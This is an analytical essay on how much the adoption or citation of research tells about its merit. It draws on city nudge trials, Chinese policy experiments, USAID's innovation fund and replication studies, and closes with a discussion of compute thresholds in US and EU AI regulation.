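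For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos asked the departments behind 73 of these trials, in 30 cities, what they now sent out. It took a year and an average of four contacts per department, but the researchers got an answer for every trial, so the record includes failures that nobody would have advertised. They counted an idea as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested nudges after the trial.

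Conditions were about as favorable as they could be for cities to act on evidence. The nudges were cheap, and city staff had helped design them for their own residents. Legal and political objections had come up before the trials began, and each city received a short, non-technical report of the results. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. Cities adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27 percent.

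Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 forecasters, most of them academics or staff of nudge units, to predict the results. Their average prediction for the overall adoption rate, 32 percent, was close. Counts published by DellaVigna and colleagues show that the forecasters were much less accurate about which nudges the cities would keep.

| Type of trial | Adoption forecast | Actual adoption |
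|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Smallest third of effects | 13% | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 49% | 38% |
| New communication | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to a communication the city already sent | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

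Cities were as likely to adopt nudges that had no effect or a harmful effect as nudges with a positive but uncertain effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, but the difference between the top and bottom thirds was not statistically significant. Whether the city already sent the communication mattered far more than the trial's results.

### The likelihood ratios

A significant positive result raised the adoption rate from 25 to 30 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A reader who was 40 percent confident that a nudge had such a result should be 44 percent confident after learning that a city adopted it. Comparing the largest third of effects with the smallest third gives a ratio of 38/17, or about 2.2, which would raise 40 percent to about 60 percent. This comparison makes the cities' judgment look better than it was, because it leaves out the middling ideas that are hardest to judge.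 Comparing the largest third with all the others gives a ratio of about 1.7, which would raise 40 percent to 53 percent.

The forecasters would have inferred too much from an adoption. Their predictions for the top and bottom thirds imply a ratio of 3.8, which would take the same reader to 72 percent. In the invented model, where some institutions check an analysis and others do not, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to about one institution in nine checking, and a ratio of 2.2 corresponds to about half.

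All of these ratios are based on small numbers. The table gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval for each. The intervals treat every trial as a separate case, although some cities ran several.

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant positive result against all other results | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 44% |
| Largest third of effects against smallest third | 2.2 | 0.8 to 6.3 | 60% |
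| Significant against other results, existing communications only | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.9 | 57% |
| Significant against other results, new communications only | 0.25 | 0.03 to 2.0 | 14% |

The data are compatible with cities ignoring the evidence and also with cities using it fairly well. The interval for effect size includes the 3.8 that the forecasters expected. A researcher would need about 1,250 trials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 25 and 30 percent. The data do make a very high ratio for statistical significance unlikely, even in a setting that suited evidence so well.

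Trials also measure merit imperfectly. Suppose that 80 percent of nudges that work, and 5 percent of those that don't, produce a significant result, and that cities respond only to that result. Cities would then adopt about 29 percent of the nudges that work and 25 percent of those that don't, and the ratio of the two adoption rates would fall from 1.2 to about 1.15.

Non-adoption was even weaker evidence. Cities passed over 70 percent of the nudges with a significant positive result and 75 percent of the others. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.93, which would lower a 40 percent probability that a nudge had a significant positive result to 38 percent.

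Some of the cities' choices may have been better than these figures suggest. A clearer letter costs nothing extra to send, so a department could reasonably keep one that had made no measurable difference. Some cities also used similar wording for other purposes or began running their own trials, and this looser kind of adoption seemed to follow the evidence more closely. It was 26 percentage points more common after a significant result, once the researchers allowed for other factors. They treat the finding as exploratory because it relies on what city staff happened to mention, but it fits Carol Weiss's view that research often influences officials without their formally adopting it.

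### Organisational inertia

Fourteen of the 20 adopted nudges were changes to something the city already sent, although only 29 percent of the trials tested such changes. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to *organisational inertia*, the tendency of an institution to keep to its existing routines. In their account, a department first decides whether to send anything, and then what it should say. If a yearly letter already exists, somebody has the job of sending it and changing the words is easy, but nobody has the job of sending a letter created only for the trial once the trial ends.

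The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. A lack of money for printing and postage was probably not the cause, because the gap was nearly identical for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send. Better management in cities that already sent letters probably did not explain it either, because the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. The researchers could not rule out every difference between departments. But whenever a city failed to adopt a new communication, it had stopped sending anything, which is consistent with inertia. If the staff had disliked the wording, some cities would presumably have sent a different version.

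Evidence seems to have mattered more when a city was already sending the communication. Among existing communications, cities adopted nine of the ten nudges with a significant positive result and five of the other 11. In five of the six trials that tested several nudges and led to adoption, the city kept the most effective one. Among new communications, cities adopted one of the 23 nudges with a significant result and five of the other 29. They dropped two that had improved the outcome by more than 20 points.

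Political fit and an existing routine both make adoption easier, but political fit may do more to weaken adoption as evidence of merit. An official who already wants a policy has less reason to check the analysis behind it. An existing routine removes an obstacle unrelated to merit and leaves officials to choose between versions. The city figures offer some support for this, although with only 21 existing communications the pattern could be partly luck. A reanalysis of the Brazilian experiment on tax reminder letters also suggests that the evidence had a larger effect where a city already sent letters, but another model fits those data equally well.

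Staff did not think that better evidence would have helped much. The researchers surveyed employees responsible for 25 trials in which a city had not adopted a successful nudge, and 45 officials from other places. Respondents rated seven kinds of help, putting priority from senior decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One explained that if a manager does not expect evaluation work, it "falls off their priority list". If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, the average gain would have been 2.70 percentage points, about three times the 0.89 that they achieved.

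### Policy experiments in China

China's central government has used trials to decide much larger matters than the cities' letters. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, compiled a record of 633 such trials from 19,812 government documents issued between 1980 and 2020. Typically a ministry announces a policy and chooses provinces to try it, and the provinces pick cities or counties. After one or more rounds, the government either extends the policy to the whole country, as it did in 54 percent of cases, or quietly lets it lapse.

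These trials were not randomised, and they measured merit less cleanly than the trials in American cities. In 81 percent of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. Local leaders also had a personal stake, since taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 percent higher chance of promotion. Local governments spent about 5 percent more on the policy area during an experiment, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. Other places did not make a similar increase when the policy reached them.

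A careful government would discount good results that came from money or effort rather than from the policy. Wang and Yang tested whether the government did this. Local governments earn money by converting farmland for building, and their earnings depend partly on the slope of the land and on national interest rates, which are unrelated to the policy being tested. If a windfall from these factors doubled a test county's land revenue in a given year, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. If a test site happened to get a new leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the policy was 7.1 points more likely to become national. The government seems to have credited the policy with results that came partly from luck and effort.

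After national roll-out, the average effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller than in the experiments. Places that resembled the test sites gained more than the others.

The government's earlier intentions also predicted which policies it adopted nationally. It adopted 62 percent of the policies for which it had published a national roll-out timetable before the experiment began, compared with 36 percent of the rest. Many of the experiments may have been partly a way of introducing a policy the government had already chosen.

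Wang and Yang's data cannot provide a likelihood ratio, because nobody has an independent measure of how good each policy was. The effects of luck are modest compared with the roll-out rate of 54 percent, so the government may still have adopted better policies more often than worse ones. It tested a reform that gave counties more control over their finances in more than 1,100 counties over about a decade, then dropped it. The first counties were rich and the later ones poorer. Wang and Yang estimate that richer counties gained from the reform, poorer ones lost, and extending it to the whole country would have had no net effect. By contrast, the government took carbon trading national after one round of trials in seven of the country's most developed places. An outsider can learn something from this difference in testing without knowing how well either policy worked.

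### Development projects funded by the United States

A third record covers charities, companies and researchers working in poorer countries. Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US Agency for International Development (USAID), gave small grants to pilot new ideas and larger ones to test or expand them. Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded the fund, studied its early grants with three colleagues. According to Kremer (2019), nine of the 41 innovations that the fund supported between 2010 and 2012, or 22 percent, reached more than a million people. DellaVigna and colleagues list the figure as 24 percent.

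Evidence predicted expansion much more strongly here than in American cities. Kremer (2024) reports that 63 percent of innovations with an earlier randomised trial reached a million people, compared with 12 percent of those without one. These percentages fit counts of five out of eight and four out of 33. The ratio of the two rates is about 5, with an interval from roughly 1.8 to 15. On these counts, innovations with an earlier trial made up 20 percent of the total but 56 percent of those that reached a million people.

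Unlike the ratio for the cities, this one compares ideas that somebody had tested with ideas that nobody had, not ideas that worked with ideas that failed. Kremer points out that innovators may pay for a trial only when they already expect success, in which case the trial would be a sign of a promising idea but would not help it spread. Teams that included development economists also did better, with 36 percent of their innovations reaching a million people, compared with 6 percent for other teams. The teams with economists may have had better ideas, or better access to funders and governments. Kremer had an interest in the result, since he helped develop both the fund and some of the innovations.

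Innovations that cost less than three dollars per person were also three times as likely to reach a million people, as were those that spread through an existing government or business network. For example, researchers in Kenya put stickers in minibuses urging passengers to object to dangerous driving, and insurance claims fell by 25 percent in a randomised trial. An insurance company then made the stickers a condition of cover. Without the insurer, the researchers would have had to persuade bus owners one at a time. As with the city letters, it is hard to tell whether existing networks helped by themselves, because the innovations that used them may also have been cheaper.

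Reaching a million people does not prove merit either. The Center for Global Development notes that only five of the nine had good data on their impact, and that expanding something that does not work wastes money. Kremer (2023) estimates in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* that the benefits of those five were at least 17 times the cost of the entire early portfolio.

Despite that record, stop-work orders froze more than 100 of the fund's active awards when the US government dissolved USAID, according to Dimagi's *Development Innovation Funding*, a podcast page from a former grantee. The fund's leaders then re-established it as an independent charity. The government closed the whole agency, so the closure is almost no evidence about the quality of the fund's projects.

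### What carries over to AI strategy

The ratio is probably lower for AI strategy than for the city letters. The cities had measured results from their own residents, and when staff mentioned those results years later, they remembered them correctly in 14 cases out of 15. A ministry that reads the registration paper has only the argument to go on. Even with measured results, cities were only slightly more likely to adopt the nudges that worked than the rest, so a reader needs a specific reason to think a ministry would do better.

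Higher stakes are one possible reason. A useless letter does little harm, so a city had little reason to study the report closely. A registration law binds companies that employ lawyers and economists, who will look for weak points in the case for it. Ministers may have to defend the threshold in public hearings. Vivalt and Coville's participants took more account of uncertainty when dividing real money, which suggests that people check more carefully when a decision counts. Advanced AI also attracts senior leaders' attention, which the city staff said they lacked.

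However, interested parties such as companies will look hard for mistakes in a rule that would cost them money and may ignore mistakes in one that suits them. The trials in American cities mostly avoided this problem because officials had settled the political objections beforehand. The high stakes of the Chinese experiments gave local leaders a reason to make the policies look better than they were. An AI company that runs a voluntary trial of a safety rule could have a similar reason to assign its best staff to the trial.

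Inertia probably affects AI policy in a similar way. A register of training runs needs a new office with trained staff, just as a new letter needed somebody to send it. A government that already collects reports on chip exports could add a question about training runs far more easily. That convenience would then explain much of the decision to ask the question, though the choice of threshold might still reflect the evidence. The city data don't support the idea that a government that creates a new office is likely to have been unusually sure of the analysis. Only one of the six new communications that cities adopted had a significant positive result, though six cases are too few to refute the idea.

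The few studies of companies that DellaVigna and colleagues list give little reason to expect laboratories to adopt good ideas reliably, even though a company that ignores a good idea loses money. In Pakistan, 14 percent of football manufacturers took up a more efficient production method after researchers showed it to them. A US car rental company tested prices that varied with the age of the car, and none of the ten sites kept them. Indian textile plants did better, and were using 46 percent of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. Each study followed ideas that researchers thought were good, and none offered the same companies a bad idea for comparison. The studies therefore estimate only the top half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a company adopts an idea if it is good.

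## Whether cited work and prominent experts turn out to be right

The trials of city letters measured how well each idea worked. Most research that reaches governments comes with no such measurement, so readers often judge it by its citation count or how well known its authors are. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have rerun hundreds of published social science studies, and the results give some idea of whether much-cited studies and prominent experts tend to be right.

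### The papers that governments cite

US government documents draw heavily on the papers that scientists cite most. Of the papers from 2005 to 2014 in their references, 14.1 percent are among the 1 percent most cited in their field and year. The share is 45.1 percent for papers that both government documents and the news media mention. A paper in the top 1 percent is about 16 times as likely to be cited in a government document as a paper outside it. Officials, or the experts who write for them, can evidently find the research that scientists pay attention to.

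The prominent papers that officials cite may not be correct. Scholars cite a paper because they rely on it, but also because it is new, surprising, on a fashionable topic or a good target for criticism. Suppose that 60 percent of the top 1 percent of papers are sound, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Suppose also that officials are 16 times as likely to cite a top paper as any other, and add no check of their own. Then 51.4 percent of the papers in government documents are sound, compared with 50.1 percent of all papers. The difference is small because officials are selecting for prominence, which in this example is only a weak sign of quality.

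### Whether much-cited papers hold up

Researchers call a finding *reproducible* if someone else gets the same result from the same data and method, *robust* if it holds up under other reasonable analyses of those data, and *replicable* if it appears again in new data. Testing reproducibility and robustness mainly shows whether the analysis was sound, while replication comes closer to showing whether the finding is correct.

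In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) examined 110 papers from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They reproduced more than 85 percent of the published claims. When they varied the analysis, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. These results may be an upper bound, because many journals do not enforce data sharing and the more experienced teams found less robustness.

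In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied a harder test, using new data to try to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They succeeded for 49.3 percent of them, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was to be expected because the project chose only positive results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent depending on the definition of success. Still, someone who knows only that a claim appeared in a well-known social science journal in those years should put its chance of replicating at about half. If a policy argument needs three such claims to hold, and they fail independently, the chance that all three hold is about 12 percent.

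Much-cited papers do not seem more likely to be right than other papers, and they may be less likely. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from three replication projects, covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half had failed to replicate, and by the end of 2019 these averaged 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, a typical paper in *Nature* or *Science* collected about 40 a year.

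Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. If so, this is another case of explaining away, and striking papers could be less reliable than others among published papers but not among submitted ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not test this because they did not see the rejected papers.

Some accounts also overstate their finding. The press release said that papers which fail to replicate are cited "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a blog post also called *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) that 153 is a difference between two averages, not a multiple. Gelman and Carol Ting, the reader he was replying to, also objected to labelling a paper "nonreplicable" because one replication missed a statistical threshold. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not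 statistically significant in the psychology replications alone, the largest of the three projects.

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, ran a broader check using 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience and 190 replication attempts. They found that citations were a weak and inconsistent predictor of accurate statistical reporting, strong evidence and successful replication, and that the relationship was sometimes negative. The evidence that much-cited papers are *less* reliable rests on 80 papers, so it is safer to conclude that a high citation count is little evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

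### What happens after a study fails

Scholars mostly keep citing papers that have failed to replicate, which limits how informative citations become over time. Of the citations Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked that were made after a failed replication, only 12 percent acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication.

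Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, likewise found that citations changed little after 95 replications from the same project. *Revised* (2019), an online analysis of these replications, found that even the original authors, who presumably knew the results, cited their own studies about as often whether or not the studies had replicated.

The best evidence of correction comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. For 228 papers that had failed to replicate, they compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number its earlier trend predicted. The papers averaged about 20.8 citations a year instead of 24.1, a drop of 14 percent, and the gap widened with time. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of the decline. Clark and colleagues did not separate approving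 citations from critical ones, so approving citations may have fallen further.

Even if the failures caused the whole decline, a new citation would still be weak evidence that a paper is sound. If two papers are alike except that one has failed to replicate, and the failure cuts its citations by 14 percent, a new citation is only 1.16 times as likely to go to the paper that held up as to the other. A reader who was 40 percent confident in a paper should be 44 percent confident after seeing someone cite it.

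Some scholars continue to cite a study that failed to replicate because they disagree with the replication, which can be reasonable. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, looked at four psychology findings that replications had strongly contradicted. Most articles that cited the original study did not mention the replication. Of those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half gave an explicit defence.

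Scientists respond much faster to a retraction than to a failed replication. According to Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*, they quickly stop citing retracted work and also cite similar papers less, even when nobody has found anything wrong with those papers. A retraction notice is attached to the original paper, whereas a failed replication is a separate article that readers may not know about.

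Policy documents appear to be less responsive. *The spread of retracted research into policy literature* (Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel, 2023) found that policy documents cited a little over 2 percent of retracted papers, which is close to some estimates for research in general. Approving citations were about twice as common as critical ones, and many came after the retraction. The comparison with research in general is rough because retractions are more common in some fields than in others. But if policy documents cite retracted and ordinary papers at similar rates, a policy citation gives almost no help in telling them apart.

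AI strategy papers seldom have even this much of a correction system. If the registration paper's author discovers that fourteen companies have enough hardware instead of nine, a new version can be posted, but a ministry's briefing note from the year before will still have the old number.

### Papers that both parties cite

Political fit strongly affects which research American policymakers cite. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, collected the scientific references in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from think tanks on the left and right. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers were cited by both sides. This is partly because a paper cited only once cannot be cited by both, but the overlap would still have been 12 to 13 percent if party had made no difference. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional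 documents, 31 percent were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 59 percent.

The papers each party cites look respectable by scientists' standards. Of the papers cited only by Democratic-controlled committees, 48 percent were in the top 5 percent of their field and year, compared with 44 percent of those cited only by Republican-controlled committees. The parties seem to choose different parts of the prominent literature.

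Selective citation can mislead readers. The left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each published a paper on the minimum wage. The Urban Institute paper cited several studies of how the minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute paper cited almost only studies of its effects on jobs and labour supply. Together they cited 62 studies, only one of which appeared in both. Even if all 62 studies were correct, someone who read only one of the papers could get a false picture of the minimum wage.

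Papers that both parties cite might therefore be better evidence, since they have satisfied readers with opposed interests. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both parties cited 6.7 percent of papers, compared with the 14.1 percent expected by chance. These papers had about 63 times as many citations as the average paper in their field, while papers cited by only one party had about 35 times as many. They were also older and less likely to be preprints. The differences remained when Furnas and Wang compared papers on nearly the same topic. The parties often cited the same papers on monetary policy and health care, but rarely did so on environmental governance and inequality. In computer science, the rate of shared citation was only 20 to 25 percent of the expected rate.

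Whether shared citation is a sign of quality depends on why both parties cite the paper. They may have tested it separately, or they may both know it because it is famous. In an invented example, 10 percent of sound papers and 10 percent of unsound papers are famous, and each party cites 20 percent of famous papers without checking them. Each party checks obscure papers, and cites 3 percent of the sound ones and 1 percent of the unsound ones. Among papers with the same fame and soundness, the two parties choose independently.

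| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One given party cites the paper | 1.6 | 52% |
| Both parties cite the paper | 1.2 | 44% |
| One given party cites the paper, and it is obscure | 3 | 67% |
| Both parties cite the paper, and it is obscure | 9 | 86% |

In this example, a citation from both parties is weaker evidence than a citation from one, because nearly all the papers cited by both are famous ones that neither has checked. Agreement is strong evidence only when fame cannot explain it. The papers that Furnas and Wang describe do look famous, but their age also fits a more favourable explanation, that both parties take up a finding once evidence for it has accumulated. Neither study tested whether shared papers replicate more often. Furnas and Wang also note that parties citing the same paper may disagree about what it shows.

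### A few authors behind many citations

Citations from several international organisations can also reflect fewer independent judgements than they appear to. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers to the intergovernmental organisations that cited them between 2015 and 2023, such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62 percent of the authors cited, accounted for 30 percent of the cited work. Ninety-seven of them had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

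Past influence also predicted future influence. International organisations cited 0.71 percent of all papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited was above 10 percent if one of its authors already had eight or more papers that these organisations had cited.

The subjects these scientists work on do not fully explain why organisations cite them more. Asatani and colleagues paired 2,450 of the scientists' climate papers with papers by other scientists on nearly identical subjects. Organisations cited 50.1 percent of the first group and 28.1 percent of the second. The pairing did not match the papers for quality, and some of these scientists may have joined the IPCC because their work was better. The citations alone therefore don't show how much of the remaining difference is due to quality and how much to the scientists' access to officials, the mechanism that theories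 of epistemic communities describe.

Organisations also tended to cite the same papers. Work by the influential scientists appeared in the documents of 1.73 times as many organisations as other cited work. Large bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank usually cited a paper first, and smaller, specialised ones followed. An information cascade would produce that order, but it would also appear if large organisations had more staff to find new research. In either case, five organisations that cite one climate model may be relying on a single assessment of it.

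Influence was more dispersed in the group of papers labelled "Data Science & AI", where 3.5 percent of authors accounted for 30 percent of the cited work and the leading authors had no clear core of regular collaborators. This makes it more likely that citations in the field reflect separate judgements. However, the label covers all of data science, so the figure is weak evidence about the much smaller group who write about AI strategy and often know one another. A young field may also look dispersed because its researchers have not yet agreed on which work is good.

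### Whether prominent experts are more often right

Officials who cannot assess a paper may rely on the reputation of its author. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock compared forecasts that political experts made over about two decades with what happened. The experts whom the media consulted most were no more accurate than less prominent ones, and if anything less accurate. Part of Tetlock's explanation was that experts who explained events with one big idea tended to be more confident and to forecast worse, but made better media guests than colleagues who kept adding qualifications.

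Fame can therefore be a misleading sign of accuracy when audiences prefer confidence or a clear story and have no record of how earlier forecasts turned out, even if they do not prefer bad forecasts. An AI strategy researcher who says a disaster will happen by a particular year is easier to quote than one who gives it a 15 percent chance over a decade.

Academic standing does not seem to be a much better guide. Brodeur and colleagues found no correlation between the robustness of economics and political science papers and their authors' characteristics, including experience and institutional prestige. This analysis was exploratory and covered only papers published in leading journals, so it does not show that prestigious authors are no more reliable than unknown ones in general.

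Authors' names may also influence reviewers. Dougherty and Horne describe an older experiment in which researchers changed the authors' names on 12 articles that psychology journals had already accepted, then resubmitted them. The journals rejected most of them, citing serious errors in their methods. The reviewers may have trusted the original names too much, or their judgements may vary so widely that a second verdict often differs from the first. Either would make the first acceptance weaker evidence that the articles were sound.

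But expertise is useful when someone asks experts a specific question and checks the answer. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups predicted which published social science claims would replicate, with success rates of 76 and 78 percent. If the forecasters were equally good at recognising claims that would hold and claims that would fail, a favourable prediction has a likelihood ratio of between 3.2 and 3.5. It would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 40 percent to about 70 percent, far more than a high citation count would.

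The forecasters had to judge each claim on its merits, whereas a scholar can cite a paper without examining it and a journalist can interview an expert without checking the expert's past forecasts. A government could get the same kind of judgement on a strategy paper by asking several specialists to estimate independently the chance that each of its claims is true. Over time it would learn which specialists to trust, but only on the kinds of claim that soon prove true or false.

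## Two cases in government: compute thresholds and AI 2027

The records on city letters and citations cover hundreds of studies, most of them about fairly simple questions. Nothing comparable exists for AI strategy, so the evidence has to come from individual ideas, and governments responded very differently to two of the best known. Compute thresholds, which impose duties on a company once it trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, entered American and European rules within a year of each other. The US vice president read *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI, but it contained little that a government could enact.

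### The claim that compute is the best first filter

Heim and Koessler published their defence of compute thresholds in 2024, after the US government had adopted one and the EU had settled on another, so their paper cannot have caused either decision. They wrote it partly because regulators were relying more and more on thresholds that only a few papers had examined.

Heim and Koessler's central claim is that training compute is the best measure *currently available* for picking out the models that officials should look at more closely. They connect compute to danger in three steps. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each step has exceptions. Some abilities get worse as models grow, others appear to jump suddenly, and the harm also depends on who wants to misuse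 a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

The rest of the argument is that compute thresholds are easy to administer. A company can easily calculate its training compute and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A company that cuts compute to escape the rule ends up with a weaker model, unless it has found a better training method. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but they take a lot of work and can't be run until the model is trained. The number of users isn't known until the model is released.

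They also argue that lawmakers should attach lighter duties to cruder measures, so they would let a threshold trigger notification and testing but not determine the safeguards.

### The laws that use a threshold

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties above the trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, protect the model from theft, share test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
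| EU AI Act (in force August 2024) | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Keep the ability to shut the model down, test it, undergo yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
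| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10^26 operations, with tests of training cost in the legislature's original version | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level there is only a proposal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs confirming that it had shared the text with a small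 number of congressional offices.

The EU and California have made compute thresholds binding, but it is too early to know whether they will become lasting practice. Trump revoked the whole US order when the presidency changed, so the revocation is almost no evidence about the merit of its threshold. California's law also faces federal pressure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

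### Why legislators chose it

The reasons on record are mostly the administrative ones. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definitions should let a company find out as early as possible whether the law covers it, be simple to apply, and be verifiable by outsiders. These are three of the six advantages that Heim and Koessler list. The match does not prove that the drafters had read the paper, since anyone designing a workable rule might want the same things.

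Another reason was to spare small firms, and it grew in importance as the bill advanced. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue test to the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later Assembly analysis lists further amendments, which raised the revenue test to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

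A revenue test also compensates for a weakness in the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million by 2030, and a threshold meant for the largest companies would cover many smaller ones.

Legislators also copied each other's figure of 10^26, which appears in the federal order and in the California and New York bills that followed. Copying can make sense even for a legislator who doubts the number, because it gives companies a single definition to follow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for this kind of alignment and warns that five or ten more state definitions would be hard to comply with. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments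 that brought it closer to California's law. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation uses no compute threshold and instead covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model.

Information cascades could explain such a run of identical choices, but the advantage of matching a neighbour's rule explains it at least as well. Either way, the American texts probably reflect about one independent judgement of where the threshold should be. The EU chose a figure ten times lower, which suggests that it did some thinking of its own, so the adopters agree on the method but not on the number.

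Newsom's two decisions are harder to interpret. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The reason may be political. SB 53 required much less of companies, so his objection to the threshold may have mattered less to him than he suggested. Or he may have applied something like Heim and Koessler's principle. SB 1047 used this crude measure to trigger shutdown controls and audits, while SB 53 uses it to trigger publication and reporting requirements.

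Between the two decisions, an expert group convened by Newsom wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presents the main provisions of SB 53 as based on the group's recommendations. Using expert recommendations is better evidence of a considered decision than copying a number. But the 10^26 figure was already in SB 1047, so the experts cannot have been its source.

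### Whether the threshold catches the right models

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere when she wrote about them in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubted that compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked the thresholds' purpose as a first filter. They accepted that better training methods would gradually weaken the link between compute and danger, but did not expect it to break suddenly.

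Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 bear on this dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many had used considerably fewer. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread on the figures, cites the company's clarification that they include the later stages of training as well as the first.

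That detail matters because Heim and Koessler had proposed counting only pre-training compute. They thought later stages added little, usually around 1 percent and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the compute would. A model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one that had used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. Anthropic's models fall below that threshold even when the later stages are counted.

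Better methods could quickly move a capability below a fixed threshold. One commenter in the forum thread guesses that techniques that became available in 2026 are equivalent to about tripling compute. If gains of this size arrived every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the US order came out, would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the European threshold as well.

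The figures also make it harder to count the models above a threshold. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders must estimate it. If estimates of Anthropic's compute were typically too high, a count based on them will include models below the threshold.

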